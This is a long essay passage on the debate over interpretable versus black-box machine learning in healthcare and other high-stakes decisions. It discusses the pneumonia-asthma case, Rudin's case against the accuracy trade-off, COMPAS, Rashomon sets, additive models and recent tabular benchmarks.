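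Blackman and Veerapen think the demand for answers is too strict, because it would also invalidate consent that hardly anyone questions. A patient with an idiopathic illness, for example, consents to treatment without knowing what caused the illness. Her case differs somewhat, though, because her doctor can list the causes he looked for and how he ruled them out, and she can ask whether he considered another. A doctor who relies on a black box alone can tell his patient only that the program is usually right. Blackman and Veerapen would answer that a doctor should never rely on it alone, and that he can still explain how he combined its output with everything else he knew.

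Molnar's last condition distinguishes today's patient from later ones. *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare*, a 2023 editorial, reports Pierce and colleagues' argument that accuracy is enough for everyday clinical decisions. They think the best reason to ask for explanations is that these could improve future care. On their view, a hospital could reasonably use a black box this year while researchers study why it works. This is safe only if the predictions stay accurate once the hospital acts on them, which depends on how it collected the data.

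### The pneumonia records

In a pneumonia project in the 1990s, a set of rules learned from patient records included one that said asthma lowers the risk of death. This kind of problem can arise when the data do not come from a controlled setting. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains how the original researchers dealt with it and then reanalyzes the records with a newer method.

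The project aimed to predict each patient's probability of dying. Hospitals could then admit the patients at high risk and treat the others at home, which costs less and is safer for them because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. But the records showed how patients fared under the care that hospitals were already giving. For patients with asthma this usually meant intensive care, and a model that relied on their good results would lead hospitals to treat them at home instead.

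Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. The researchers compared models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one set of records, the networks scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a linear model that converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, scored 0.77. On a second set, the networks led by only about 0.02.

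The researchers nevertheless chose logistic regression. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see the negative weight and change it to zero or to a positive number. They knew ways to repair the networks too, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, Caruana and colleagues suggest that if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend sending them home.

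Two decades later Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of readable model on the second set of records, which covers 14,199 patients with 46 features each. About 11% of the patients had died. The model was a GA2M, a generalized additive model that also includes terms for selected pairs of features, such as age combined with cancer. They trained it on 9,847 patients, tested it on the other 4,352, and compared it with a plain GAM, logistic regression and two methods that combine many decision trees, random forests and LogitBoost:

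| Model | AUC on the pneumonia test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 |
| GAM | 0.8542 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 |

They did not retrain the old neural networks. With a lead of 0.02 over logistic regression, the networks would score about 0.86, and *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk by Caruana, describes the new readable model as equally accurate. London says researchers preferred a less accurate model because they could read it, which is true of the choice in the 1990s, but the later model lost little or no accuracy on these records. The differences in the table are small, and results from one hospital problem cannot show how large the loss would be elsewhere.

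The GA2M also learned that asthma lowers the risk, and the researchers could see this on the asthma graph. Each term adds to or subtracts from a patient's total score, and a formula turns the total into a probability:

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

An average patient has a total of about −2.2, or a predicted risk of 10%. If the asthma term subtracts 0.3, an otherwise average patient with asthma has a total of −2.5 and a predicted risk of 7.6%. If a doctor redraws the graph so that asthma adds 0.3, the total becomes −1.9 and the risk 13%. The doctor has to choose the new number from medical knowledge, because it can't be estimated from the records.

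The hospital could not have found the problem by testing the model on held-out patients, because those with asthma had also received intensive care. A team that chose between the original and corrected models by test score would choose the dangerous original, because the corrected one predicts deaths that intensive care prevented and so is less accurate on these patients.

In a keynote talk, Caruana (2017) imagined a model trained on a million patients, with thousands of good clinical features and an AUC of 0.95 on test data. He said it would not be safe to use on real patients, because an expert must first be able to understand and edit it.

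The GA2M exposed patterns that the original project had missed. A history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier or more aggressive care. This supports interpretability, but it also shows a limit, because someone has to look at the right weight and have a reason to find it odd. The researchers in the 1990s could read their logistic regression and still recognised neither problem. If doctors had held no opinion about asthma and pneumonia, people might have accepted the asthma rule as a discovery.

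London, by contrast, thinks the model correctly predicted who dies under the usual care, which is what the records could show. It could even help a hospital find patients for whom the usual care isn't enough. But using it to decide who needs care would be a mistake, because that depends on what happens when the care changes. His remedy is to be clear about which decisions a set of data can support and to test the model for exactly those decisions.

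London is right about where the fault lies, but somebody still had to notice it. The researchers had planned from the start to use the predictions for admissions, and they saw from the asthma rule that the records did not suit that purpose. London adds that with fuller information on treatment, even a simple model would have learned how dangerous asthma is for patients outside intensive care. That would require records of enough asthma patients who had not received intensive care, but hospitals had sent most asthma patients to intensive care.

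A trial of the kind London recommends might have caught the error. The project had planned one, and the neural networks were strong candidates for it. But some asthma patients in the trial would have been sent home because of a network's prediction, and the researchers might have discovered the fault only when those patients died. Drug developers test substances on animals first to reduce this kind of risk. Reading a model before a trial can serve a similar purpose without replacing the trial.

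### What an average score can hide

A model can also have a high overall score while failing a small group so badly that any test on that group would show it. Suppose a hospital tests two models on 10,000 patients, of whom 200 belong to a subgroup, such as people with a rare blood disorder. Model A is correct for 98% of the other patients but for none of the subgroup. Model B is correct for 95% of all patients.

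| | Other patients (9,800) | Subgroup (200) | All patients (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, correct predictions | 9,604 | 0 | 9,604 (96.04%) |
| Model B, correct predictions | 9,310 | 190 | 9,500 (95.00%) |

Model A's overall score is just over one percentage point higher. A hospital that looks only at the last column will choose A and then get every patient with the blood disorder wrong. If all mistakes are equally serious, A is still the better choice, because it makes 104 fewer. But most people would object to a system that fails the same 200 patients every time, and the overall score does not reflect this objection.

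People who put performance first have a good answer: the hospital can report accuracy separately for each subgroup. This would make the zero in the middle column obvious without anyone having to understand either model. Blackman and Veerapen similarly think researchers can look for bias in a black box by evaluating its results.

The answer works as long as the testers know which subgroups to examine. Even if each of the 46 features in the pneumonia records were a yes or no, they would form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 triples. A computer could check all of them, but many of the groups would be tiny. If three unrelated conditions each affect a tenth of patients, only about four of the 4,352 test patients will have all three, and a model could get four patients wrong by chance. Some groups are not recorded in the data at all. Pregnancy is not among the 46 features, so nobody could have used them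 to test the model on pregnant women. A readable model would have had no pregnancy term to inspect either.

The asthma problem is different because testing subgroups would not have exposed it. A tester who checked the asthma patients separately would have found that the model predicted their outcomes well. A subgroup test compares predictions with recorded outcomes, so it cannot show that the outcomes would change if the hospital followed the predictions. To discover that, the tester needs to know how the hospital treated these patients, or to run a trial.

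Developers face a further problem when they choose among models with the same score. Training a neural network usually begins from random weights, and a different starting point can produce a different network. Two networks can then be equally accurate on the test data but make different predictions in use, for patients unlike those in the test. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, because the data and the test do not determine which of these models the developer gets.

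Chest X-rays show how this could happen. Grote describes a study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee of networks that detected Covid-19 from such images with high accuracy. Many relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders instead of signs of disease. If one network had learned to recognise damaged lungs and another had learned which text markers the Covid ward uses, they could score the same on images from that hospital. The second network would fail at a hospital with different markers, and a buyer could not have told from the original scores which network she was getting.

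The developer can also test both networks on images from a second hospital, or cover the markers and see whether the predictions change. But she has to think of the markers first. Grote doubts that developers could remove every misleading clue from medical images, because there are usually too many. Inspecting what a network relies on can suggest which test to run, though the method of inspection can itself be wrong.

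### Whether evidence about a model travels as well as evidence about a drug

London's comparison assumes that a successful trial of a model supports its use elsewhere much as a successful drug trial does. Grote disagrees. He says that if a drug trial includes enough patients from all the relevant groups, doctors can often expect a similar effect outside the trial. But a model may perform much worse in another hospital in the same city because that hospital uses different cameras, labels its data differently or treats a different mix of patients.

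His example comes from Beede and colleagues' study of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. During training the model had outperformed specialists. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many photographs that the model could not grade.

This shows that accuracy in the laboratory does not guarantee usefulness in a clinic, but it gives little support to the case for interpretability. An interpretable model would have received the same bad photographs, and staff could discover the problem by trying the system out. The hospital needed a local test, which London also recommends. Grote himself says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to perform well in new places.

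The pneumonia records contain an example that supports his argument better. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of the patients, meaning that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. Caruana and colleagues noticed an odd shape in the heart-rate graph and discovered that the records contained no patient with a heart rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered every rate in that range as zero. If a second hospital entered the true figure, say 72, the model would receive values that were absent from its training data. Unlike aspirin, whose effect doesn't depend on how staff fill in forms, the model might do well in every test at the first hospital and give unreliable predictions at the second, even though the patients and their illness were the same.

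Blackman and Veerapen reply that developers can prevent such failures by being open about how they built and tested a model. A doctor can then compare her patient with the people in the training data, just as she would check whether a drug trial had included patients of the same age. They add that an explanation can sound sensible even when the prediction is wrong. Openness about training and testing works for differences that a developer thinks to document, such as age or ethnicity. It would have worked for the heart rates only if somebody had known about the zeros, which Caruana and colleagues found by looking at the model.

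Grote further objects to London that a trial measures a model's average performance, from which a doctor may not be able to judge whether the model is right about a particular patient. He acknowledges that drug trials have the same weakness, so this objection is not specific to models. He also thinks that London leaves the doctor little to do except defer to the model. If she doesn't know which facts the model used, she cannot tell when to overrule it, and Grote cites studies in which faulty algorithmic diagnoses misled doctors.

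Durán and Jongsma, who put reliability first, try to specify what a developer must show. In their 2021 account, which Grote discusses, a model should pass validation and robustness checks, have a record of use that includes its failures, and be supported by expert knowledge. Grote thinks these are the right requirements but too vague to apply. Durán and Jongsma define a reliable model as one that is more likely to be correct than an unreliable one, so a model could qualify by being slightly better than a very bad predecessor.

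### Whether preferring interpretability costs lives

London's most serious objection is that if a hospital chooses a model its doctors can read over a more accurate black box, it will miss some illnesses the black box would have caught. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence that patients gain something in return. The public may partly agree with him. Hatherley and colleagues mention a study of citizens' juries whose members were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in health care than in other settings.

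Hatherley and colleagues reply that a prediction helps a patient only if a doctor does something useful with it. Doctors may ignore a correct warning, misread a probability or follow a mistaken recommendation. They cite research on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. This aversion is most common among experts, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people who find it opaque. A less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore do patients more good than a more accurate one that they distrust.

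Some invented numbers show what this argument needs. Suppose doctors alone are right about 80% of patients, a black box about 95% and a readable model about 92%. Doctors follow the black box in 60% of cases and the readable model in 90%, and otherwise use their own judgement. If they choose at random when to follow it, the results are:

- with the black box, 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 80 = 89% correct
- with the readable model, 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 80 = 90.8% correct

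Doctors make more correct decisions with the readable model, although it is less accurate. But if they followed the black box in 80% of cases, they would be right about 92% of patients and would do better with the black box. The two models give equal results when doctors follow the black box in 72% of cases. Hatherley and colleagues show that accuracy alone does not determine which model is better to use, but they don't give a clinical case in which a less accurate, readable model produced better outcomes. They also say that when they wrote in 2022, even the most accurate medical systems lacked evidence of benefit to patients, so neither side had the data it needed.

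If doctors reject good advice because they find it opaque, a hospital could train them to rely more on the black box instead of switching to a readable model. Hatherley and colleagues answer that designers have to work with users as they are, so even an unjustified preference for readable models may be a reason to build such models.

Hatherley and colleagues accuse London's side of assuming that greater accuracy leads to better health. This is a fair criticism of developers who publish only test scores, but less fair to London, who wants trials to measure what happens to patients. Such a trial would include doctors who ignore the model or misuse it. If the black box still produced better outcomes, Hatherley and colleagues would have little reason to oppose it, and they say they do not want to ban black boxes. Since they reject a blanket preference for accuracy and London rejects one for simplicity,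 they mostly disagree about which side has to produce evidence first. London puts that burden on anyone who would accept lower accuracy, while Hatherley and colleagues think a hospital cannot assume that the more accurate system is better for patients.

Blackman and Veerapen found no consensus among writers on medical AI either. They searched six databases in May 2024 and analysed 34 publications that argued for or against the need for explainability, and they found no trend over time. The publications repeatedly treated two authors, London and Luciano Floridi, as figureheads. Floridi wants explicability to become a fifth principle of medical ethics for AI, beside autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice.

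Blackman and Veerapen conclude that the arguments so far do not make explainability necessary. They make an exception for black boxes that decide on their own, because patients have a right to understand and appeal such decisions. Where a doctor decides, they think she can treat the black box as one source of advice among several. This depends on whether she can tell when the advice is bad, and they cite a study of radiologists which found that clinicians struggle to distinguish accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones. They use this finding against people who expect doctors to correct a model's errors after reading its explanations. It is equally a problem for their own proposal, since a doctor without an explanation must also decide when to overrule the model.

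## Whether interpretable models predict less well

London's warning that a preference for simple models causes deaths applies only if simple models predict less well. On the pneumonia records, a readable model lost little or no accuracy, but those records cover a single medical problem. Researchers have since compared readable models with black boxes on more than a hundred other datasets, and how much accuracy the readable models lose depends heavily on the kind of data.

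### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as tables with columns for age, income or number of previous arrests. She says that on such data, neural networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules, if the data is well prepared.

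Rudin cites a DARPA chart as an example of the belief that interpretable models are less accurate. The chart, which the American military's research agency printed in a 2016 call for proposals on explainable AI, shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. Neither axis has units, and the curve does not come from data. Rudin doubts that a fair experiment could produce it. Comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018, for example, would not show that interpretable models in general are less accurate.

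The chart also seems to be based on the assumption that the dataset stays fixed. In practice, analysts look at the first results, correct mistakes they find in the data, and train again. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables from the 1890s. The algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the records and false assumptions about how the data had arisen. The most accurate models they found were sparse (they used few features).

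This is good evidence for using a readable model during development, but weaker evidence for using one as the final model, because a black box can also be trained on the corrected data. Rudin herself accepts that black boxes are useful during development, for instance to find out what accuracy is achievable.

In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO told entrants to build a black box that predicted whether borrowers would default, and then to explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models predicted just as well as black boxes on these data, and an additive model by her own group won one of the prizes.

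Rudin also suspects that published research exaggerates the differences between methods. Reviewers often reject papers that report small gains, so researchers have a reason to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. But this incentive also affects people who publish new interpretable methods, including most of those who wrote the recent benchmarks.

Cynthia Rudin says she has worked on many applications in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, and has not yet found a high-stakes decision that needs a fully black-box model. Much of the data in these fields comes in tables, so her experience is a good guide to tabular data but less so to X-rays or speech.

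### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, the secret reoffending score that American courts use. CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short lists of rules, produced the following model from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
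3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that on the Broward County data its rates of true and false positives and negatives are similar to those of the three rules.

The number of factors matters because people type them in. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3% of forms with three entries. Rudin says that such errors have sometimes determined bail decisions.

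The rules also make the model easier to challenge. A 19-year-old man with no criminal record can see that it predicts his arrest from his age and sex alone, and his lawyer can argue that no court should use the model.

But COMPAS is a poor example of a complex black box. Experts designed it from surveys rather than training it on data, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that keeping the model secret and using 130 factors added little or no accuracy in Florida. Rudin relies on other studies to compare interpretable models with complex ones. They found that standard and interpretable machine learning predict reoffending about equally well, for several definitions of reoffending and many types of crime.

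Two models can also be equally accurate without either being very accurate. If chance and later events largely determine who is arrested, no model will predict arrests well from a person's file, and a model with only three rules may capture most of the predictive information in it.

### The Rashomon set

Rudin has a more general argument for expecting accurate simple models, which she credits to work with Semenova and Parr. It uses the idea of a Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Take a class of models F, such as all decision trees, and let L(f) be the loss of model f on the data. If f* is the model in the class with the lowest loss and ε is a small tolerance, then:

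Rashomon set = all models f in F for which L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

With the share of wrong predictions as the loss and a tolerance of 0.02, for example, the set contains every model that makes at most two more mistakes per hundred cases than the best one. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The data are finite and uncertain, so they often fail to single out one model. Many models that predict differently from one another can have nearly the lowest loss.
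2. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains some models that a simpler function can approximate closely.
3. A close approximation makes nearly the same predictions, so its loss is nearly the same and it can belong to the set too.
4. An accurate and simple model therefore probably exists.

A small calculation shows why noisy data make the set larger. Suppose the best rule for predicting arrests is wrong about a share ρ of people, because chance reverses their outcomes in a way that has nothing to do with their features. A second model disagrees with the best rule about a share d of people. It is wrong when it agrees with the rule and chance reverses the outcome, or when it disagrees and chance does not:

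error = (1 − d)ρ + d(1 − ρ) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)d

When outcomes are noisy, a simple model can differ more from the best rule and still predict nearly as well. If chance reverses a fraction ρ of outcomes, a model that disagrees with the best rule on a fraction d of people has an error rate (1 − 2ρ)d higher than the best rule's. If the tolerance is two percentage points and there is no noise, the model can disagree with the best rule on at most 2% of people. The limit rises to 5% if chance reverses 30% of outcomes, and to 10% if it reverses 40%.

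Researchers can get a hint of how many different models fit a dataset well before they look for a simple one. If random forests, neural networks and other quite different methods all score about the same on the dataset, many different models probably fit it well. Rudin suspects that this is common.

The argument does not guarantee that a simple model exists for any particular dataset, or provide a way to find one. Step 2 is only probable, and even a huge set of models could contain only complicated ones. The result also depends on the tolerance. Two extra mistakes per hundred may be acceptable when predicting which customers will cancel a subscription, but not when screening for cancer.

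When the Rashomon set is large, a slight change in the data can make an algorithm choose a completely different tree. Critics regard this as a defect of decision trees. Rudin sees it as an advantage, since an expert can pick whichever of the equally accurate trees makes most sense to her, though Rudin acknowledges that some interpretability researchers disagree. The people whom the model judges may also object, because their outcome can depend on which model the expert happened to prefer. In the calculation with 40% noise, two almost equally accurate models can disagree about one person in ten.

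### Additive models with pairs of features

For tables, the strongest all-round candidates for an accurate readable model are GAMs, which add up one curve per feature. The full formula also has a link function g, which converts the outcome to a scale on which adding makes sense:

g(expected outcome) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The function g can leave a house price unchanged, but it usually converts a probability p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). This conversion reverses the formula that turned the pneumonia model's totals into probabilities.

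In this form the effect of one feature can never depend on another. An extra bedroom adds the same amount to the price of a house in the city as in the country. To allow for such dependence, the GA2M that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia records adds terms for selected pairs:

g(expected outcome) = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

The first sum is over the features and the second is over the selected pairs. A person can still read each pair term as a heat map with one feature on each axis.

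An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a popular program for fitting this kind of model. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, describe its method as cyclic gradient boosting with decision trees. For house prices it would work roughly like this:

1. Predict the average price for every house and record the error for each.
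2. Take one feature, such as floor area, and fit a small tree that predicts the errors from floor area alone. Add a fraction of its output to the floor-area curve.
3. Recalculate the errors, do the same for the next feature, and go round all the features many times.
4. Find the pairs of features that would do most to reduce the remaining errors, and fit a term for each chosen pair with small trees that use both features.

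The finished model may contain thousands of trees, but each tree contributes to only one curve or map, so a person can see the total effect of floor area without inspecting the trees. XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used black boxes, also add up many small trees fitted to the remaining errors, but each of their trees can combine several features, so the sum does not separate into readable parts.

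An EBM limited to pairwise interactions cannot represent an outcome that depends on three or more features jointly. Cheon, Joo and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions*, generated artificial data in which the outcome was the product of several features plus a little noise. With five or six features in the product, the EBM did no better than always predicting the average. The Rashomon argument doesn't help here, because there is little noise and no sum of single-feature curves and pairwise terms comes close to the product.

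### Benchmarks on tables

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive recent study of interpretable models, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They tested nine methods on 137 regression datasets, where the task was to predict a number, and seven methods on 79 classification datasets, where the task was to choose between two categories. Four methods can do both tasks and are counted twice in the usual total of sixteen.

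The study includes no black boxes, so it cannot measure the accuracy trade-off, but it shows how much interpretable models differ in accuracy. EBMs were the most accurate on the regression tasks. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, was close behind, and the linear models were near the bottom. A researcher who uses linear regression to represent all interpretable models will therefore exaggerate the trade-off. On the classification tasks, EBMs had a slight lead, but most of the other methods were hard to tell apart.

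A 2025 comparison by Kruschel and co-authors focuses on GAMs. Billa and colleagues say it provides strong evidence against the presumed trade-off but leaves out other kinds of interpretable model and uses a narrower selection of datasets.

Cheon and colleagues do include a black box. They compared EBMs with LightGBM and with MJBoost, a method of their own, on standard collections of tasks:

| Tasks | Measure | EBM | LightGBM |
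|---|---|---|---|
| 35 regression | Average rank among the three methods (1 is best) | 2.71 | 1.49 |
| 32 with two categories | Average AUC | 0.895 | 0.894 |
| 32 with two categories | Average rank by log-loss (1 is best) | 2.16 | 1.72 |
| 11 with three or more categories | Average accuracy | 0.782 | 0.772 |

The black box, LightGBM, was clearly better on the regression tasks. Cheon and colleagues compare each method with their own, and their figures imply that the EBM's typical error was on average about 22% larger than LightGBM's, though a few tasks with very large differences raise this average. The gap was smaller for house prices around Seattle, where the EBM's typical error in one test was $105,300 and LightGBM's was $100,600. The set-up may explain part of the difference, because the researchers tuned LightGBM for each task but ran the EBM on its default settings.

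With two categories, the methods had equal AUC, which measures how well they rank cases by risk. LightGBM did somewhat better on log-loss, which also penalises probabilities that are too high or too low, but the differences among the three methods were not statistically significant. With three or more categories, the EBM was slightly more accurate. The trade-off might be smaller for categories than for numbers. One possible reason, based on the Rashomon argument, is that a yes-or-no outcome such as default often depends partly on luck, whereas some of the regression tasks concern machines whose output follows almost exactly from their inputs.

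MJBoost adds terms that combine many features, to close the gap in accuracy. It was significantly more accurate than LightGBM on 10 of the 35 regression tasks, less accurate on 12, and tied on the rest. Cheon and colleagues report that the readable curves and maps typically reproduce 99.2% of the variation in its predictions. Removing the unreadable part still increased the error by 4.1% in the median case, and made it about 21 times as large on a dataset about the frame rates of computer games. When a model is nearly perfect, a small part of the variation in its predictions can account for most of its advantage.

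The tabular foundation model is a newer alternative to gradient-boosted trees. It is a neural network trained in advance on many datasets, often artificial ones. Given a table of past cases, it predicts new ones without further training. Jia and colleagues compared one such model, TabPFN, with five other methods on regression datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than 10 features. TabPFN had the best average rank, 1.63, compared with 2.26 for the EBM, 3.30 for XGBoost, 4.33 for linear regression and 4.78 for a single decision tree.

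Jia and colleagues used the black box, TabPFN, to find which features interact, then gave the EBM in this test terms for four of these interactions. Some of the terms could involve three features, which are harder to plot than pairs. The result still supports Rudin's view that a black box can be a useful step towards a readable model. However, ranks do not show how large the differences were, and the team includes Caruana, who helped to develop EBMs.

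A sceptic could point to Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, who compared XGBoost with the two most familiar readable models. These are their macro F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that gives every category equal importance and has a maximum of 1:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Churn | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
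| Adult | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Spambase | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 |
| Car | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |
| Covertype | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Gesture | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |

XGBoost scored highest on all seven datasets. On the credit and churn data, the better of the two interpretable models scored only 0.015 lower, but on the gesture data it scored 0.19 lower. Rudin's claim that logistic regression usually does about as well therefore holds for some datasets and fails badly for others. The comparison omits explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which might have done better.

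Elhadri and colleagues propose a neural network whose internal features they describe with short rules. It scored 0.634 on the gesture data, close to XGBoost, and 0.878 on Covertype, well behind XGBoost. They call the network fully interpretable, but concede that they learn the rules afterwards and cannot find one for every feature. An average prediction on Covertype involves 115 active features, far more than a person could keep in mind.

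In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) make a foundation model partly readable by changing its last stage so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. A doctor, for example, could see which earlier patients a prediction came from. On 55 classification datasets, versions of this model were right about 82.8% to 82.9% of the time, compared with 83.3% for TabICL, the foundation model they were built from.

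However, one of the best versions spread its weight as widely as if it had used 29% of the past cases equally. With 10,000 patients on record, the doctor would have to look through 2,900 of them. Limiting the model to five past cases reduced accuracy to 81.3%. Even then, the doctor would see which five patients the network treated as similar but not why, because its calculation of similarity is complicated. On a diabetes dataset, the chosen patients resembled the new one mainly in blood glucose and body mass index, which are sensible things to match on.

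### The cost of finding a simple model

Simple models can be hard to find. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The person who builds the model chooses λ, the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01, the list gets an extra rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Finding the best list is difficult because there are so many possible lists. With 100 candidate conditions, there are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose ten and put them in order. CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out large groups of lists without checking each one, and it found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute. Ordinary decision-tree programs avoid the problem by choosing one question at a time, which is fast but can produce a tree much larger than necessary.

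Billa and colleagues found that GOSDT, a program that looks for the best small tree, took about a hundred times as long to train as an ordinary decision tree. Its trees were much smaller and almost as accurate.

EBMs also take longer to train than black boxes. On the 35 regression tasks, Cheon and colleagues used 68 hours of processor time for EBMs and 19 for LightGBM, including the time spent tuning it. They fit 350 models with each method, which works out to about 12 minutes per model for EBMs and 3 for LightGBM. A hospital that trains one model a year would hardly notice the difference, but it could matter to a company that retrains thousands of models every day.

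Staff time may cost more than computing. Someone who knows the subject has to choose meaningful features and decide what would make the model readable, and Rudin admits that many organisations have no analysts who can do this. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand before an algorithm helped him. She argues that for serious decisions this work costs less than a flawed model would, though her argument hardly applies to a model that recommends films.

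### Images, sound and text

In a photograph, each input is the brightness or colour of one pixel. The same pixel may show a bird's beak in one picture and the sky in the next, so a GAM's curve for that pixel would be meaningless and have almost no predictive value. A sparse model that used only five pixels would be simple but also useless. Sound recordings have the same problem. Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm makes a real difference for images and speech, and that deep learning performs much better on images.

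Rudin thinks some interpretability is still possible without a loss of accuracy. Her group gives an image network an extra layer that stores parts of training pictures as prototypes, such as the typical head of a particular species of sparrow. The network compares parts of a new picture with the prototypes, adds up the similarities for each species, and uses the sums to choose its answer. Rudin reports that these networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones her group built them from, though they are harder to train.

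A user can see that the network matched the bird's head with a sparrow's head, but not whether it relied on the colour, the shape of the beak or something in the background, because a large neural network still calculates the similarity. Nobody can follow a prototype network from input to output as a defendant can follow the three rules. Rudin says that interpretability has no clear definition for images and that each application needs its own. This is reasonable, but it makes her claim easier to defend.

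How well interpretable models predict from text depends on the task. The Spambase dataset supplies each email as a list of numbers, such as how often certain words and symbols appear, and logistic regression scores only 0.036 below XGBoost on it. Word counts discard too much information, including word order, for translating a document or answering a question about it. No interpretable model comes close to large neural networks on these tasks, although some researchers are trying to make language models sparse enough to read.

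### Which data favour which model

Rudin is largely right about tables with meaningful columns and uncertain outcomes, such as reoffending, loan default and many medical risks. A good GAM will usually come close to the best black box on such tables, and sometimes a few rules will too. People who put performance first are right about raw images, sound, most language and some tables, especially those where the outcome is a number almost fully determined by several features acting together.

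It is hard to know how well an interpretable model will predict on a table that nobody has tested yet. Billa and colleagues tried to predict which interpretable method would do best on a dataset from characteristics such as its size and how much its categories overlap. This worked fairly well for regression but hardly at all for classification. A bank or hospital that wants to know how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by using an interpretable model therefore has to train both kinds of model and compare them on its own data.

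Rudin proposes two rules that would make organisations consider interpretable models. The stricter one would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She concedes that if governments applied it too broadly, companies might stop working on useful products, since it is hard to charge for a model that anyone can copy. The milder rule would only require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. A company could meet this requirement with a carelessly built interpretable model, but Rudin expects the risk of criticism to discourage this, because a rival or a university could publish a better one.

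## The objection that interpretability slows adoption

Cynthia Rudin, who wants governments to discourage black boxes in high-stakes decisions, concedes that too broad a rule could drive companies away from useful products. People who object that interpretability slows adoption think this happens often and does a lot of harm. They argue that a model that could catch cancers early does no good while its developers are still trying to explain it.

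The objection combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a legal duty to explain would keep useful systems off the market. The second is that explanations take time and money to produce even where no law requires them. The third is that disclosure reveals trade secrets or helps people manipulate the system's decisions.

### How a duty to explain could become a ban

Suppose a lender's neural network predicts defaults better than any model its staff can understand. If the law requires a true and specific reason for every refusal, and nobody can reliably find out why the network rejects an applicant, the lender cannot lawfully use it. The requirement then works as a ban, although no legislator voted for one. This harms borrowers whom the less accurate model rejects and who never learn that the network would have approved them.

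An American regulator accepted this consequence for credit. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB, the federal bureau that oversees consumer lending, said that creditors must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. A lender that cannot identify its reasons therefore has to use a different model.

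The more explanation a law requires, the more systems it excludes. If a lender only has to say which facts would have changed the result, it can do so for almost any model by altering the application and running the model again. Hardly any neural network would qualify under a law that required an account of the whole computation. The claim about bans therefore has to be judged against the wording of actual laws.

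### What explanations cost

Even without a legal duty, readable models can take longer to build and train. Experts have to review the model, someone has to check that any post hoc explanation is faithful, and much of this work recurs whenever the company retrains the model. If the model works, the delay in using it is a bigger drawback than the extra work.

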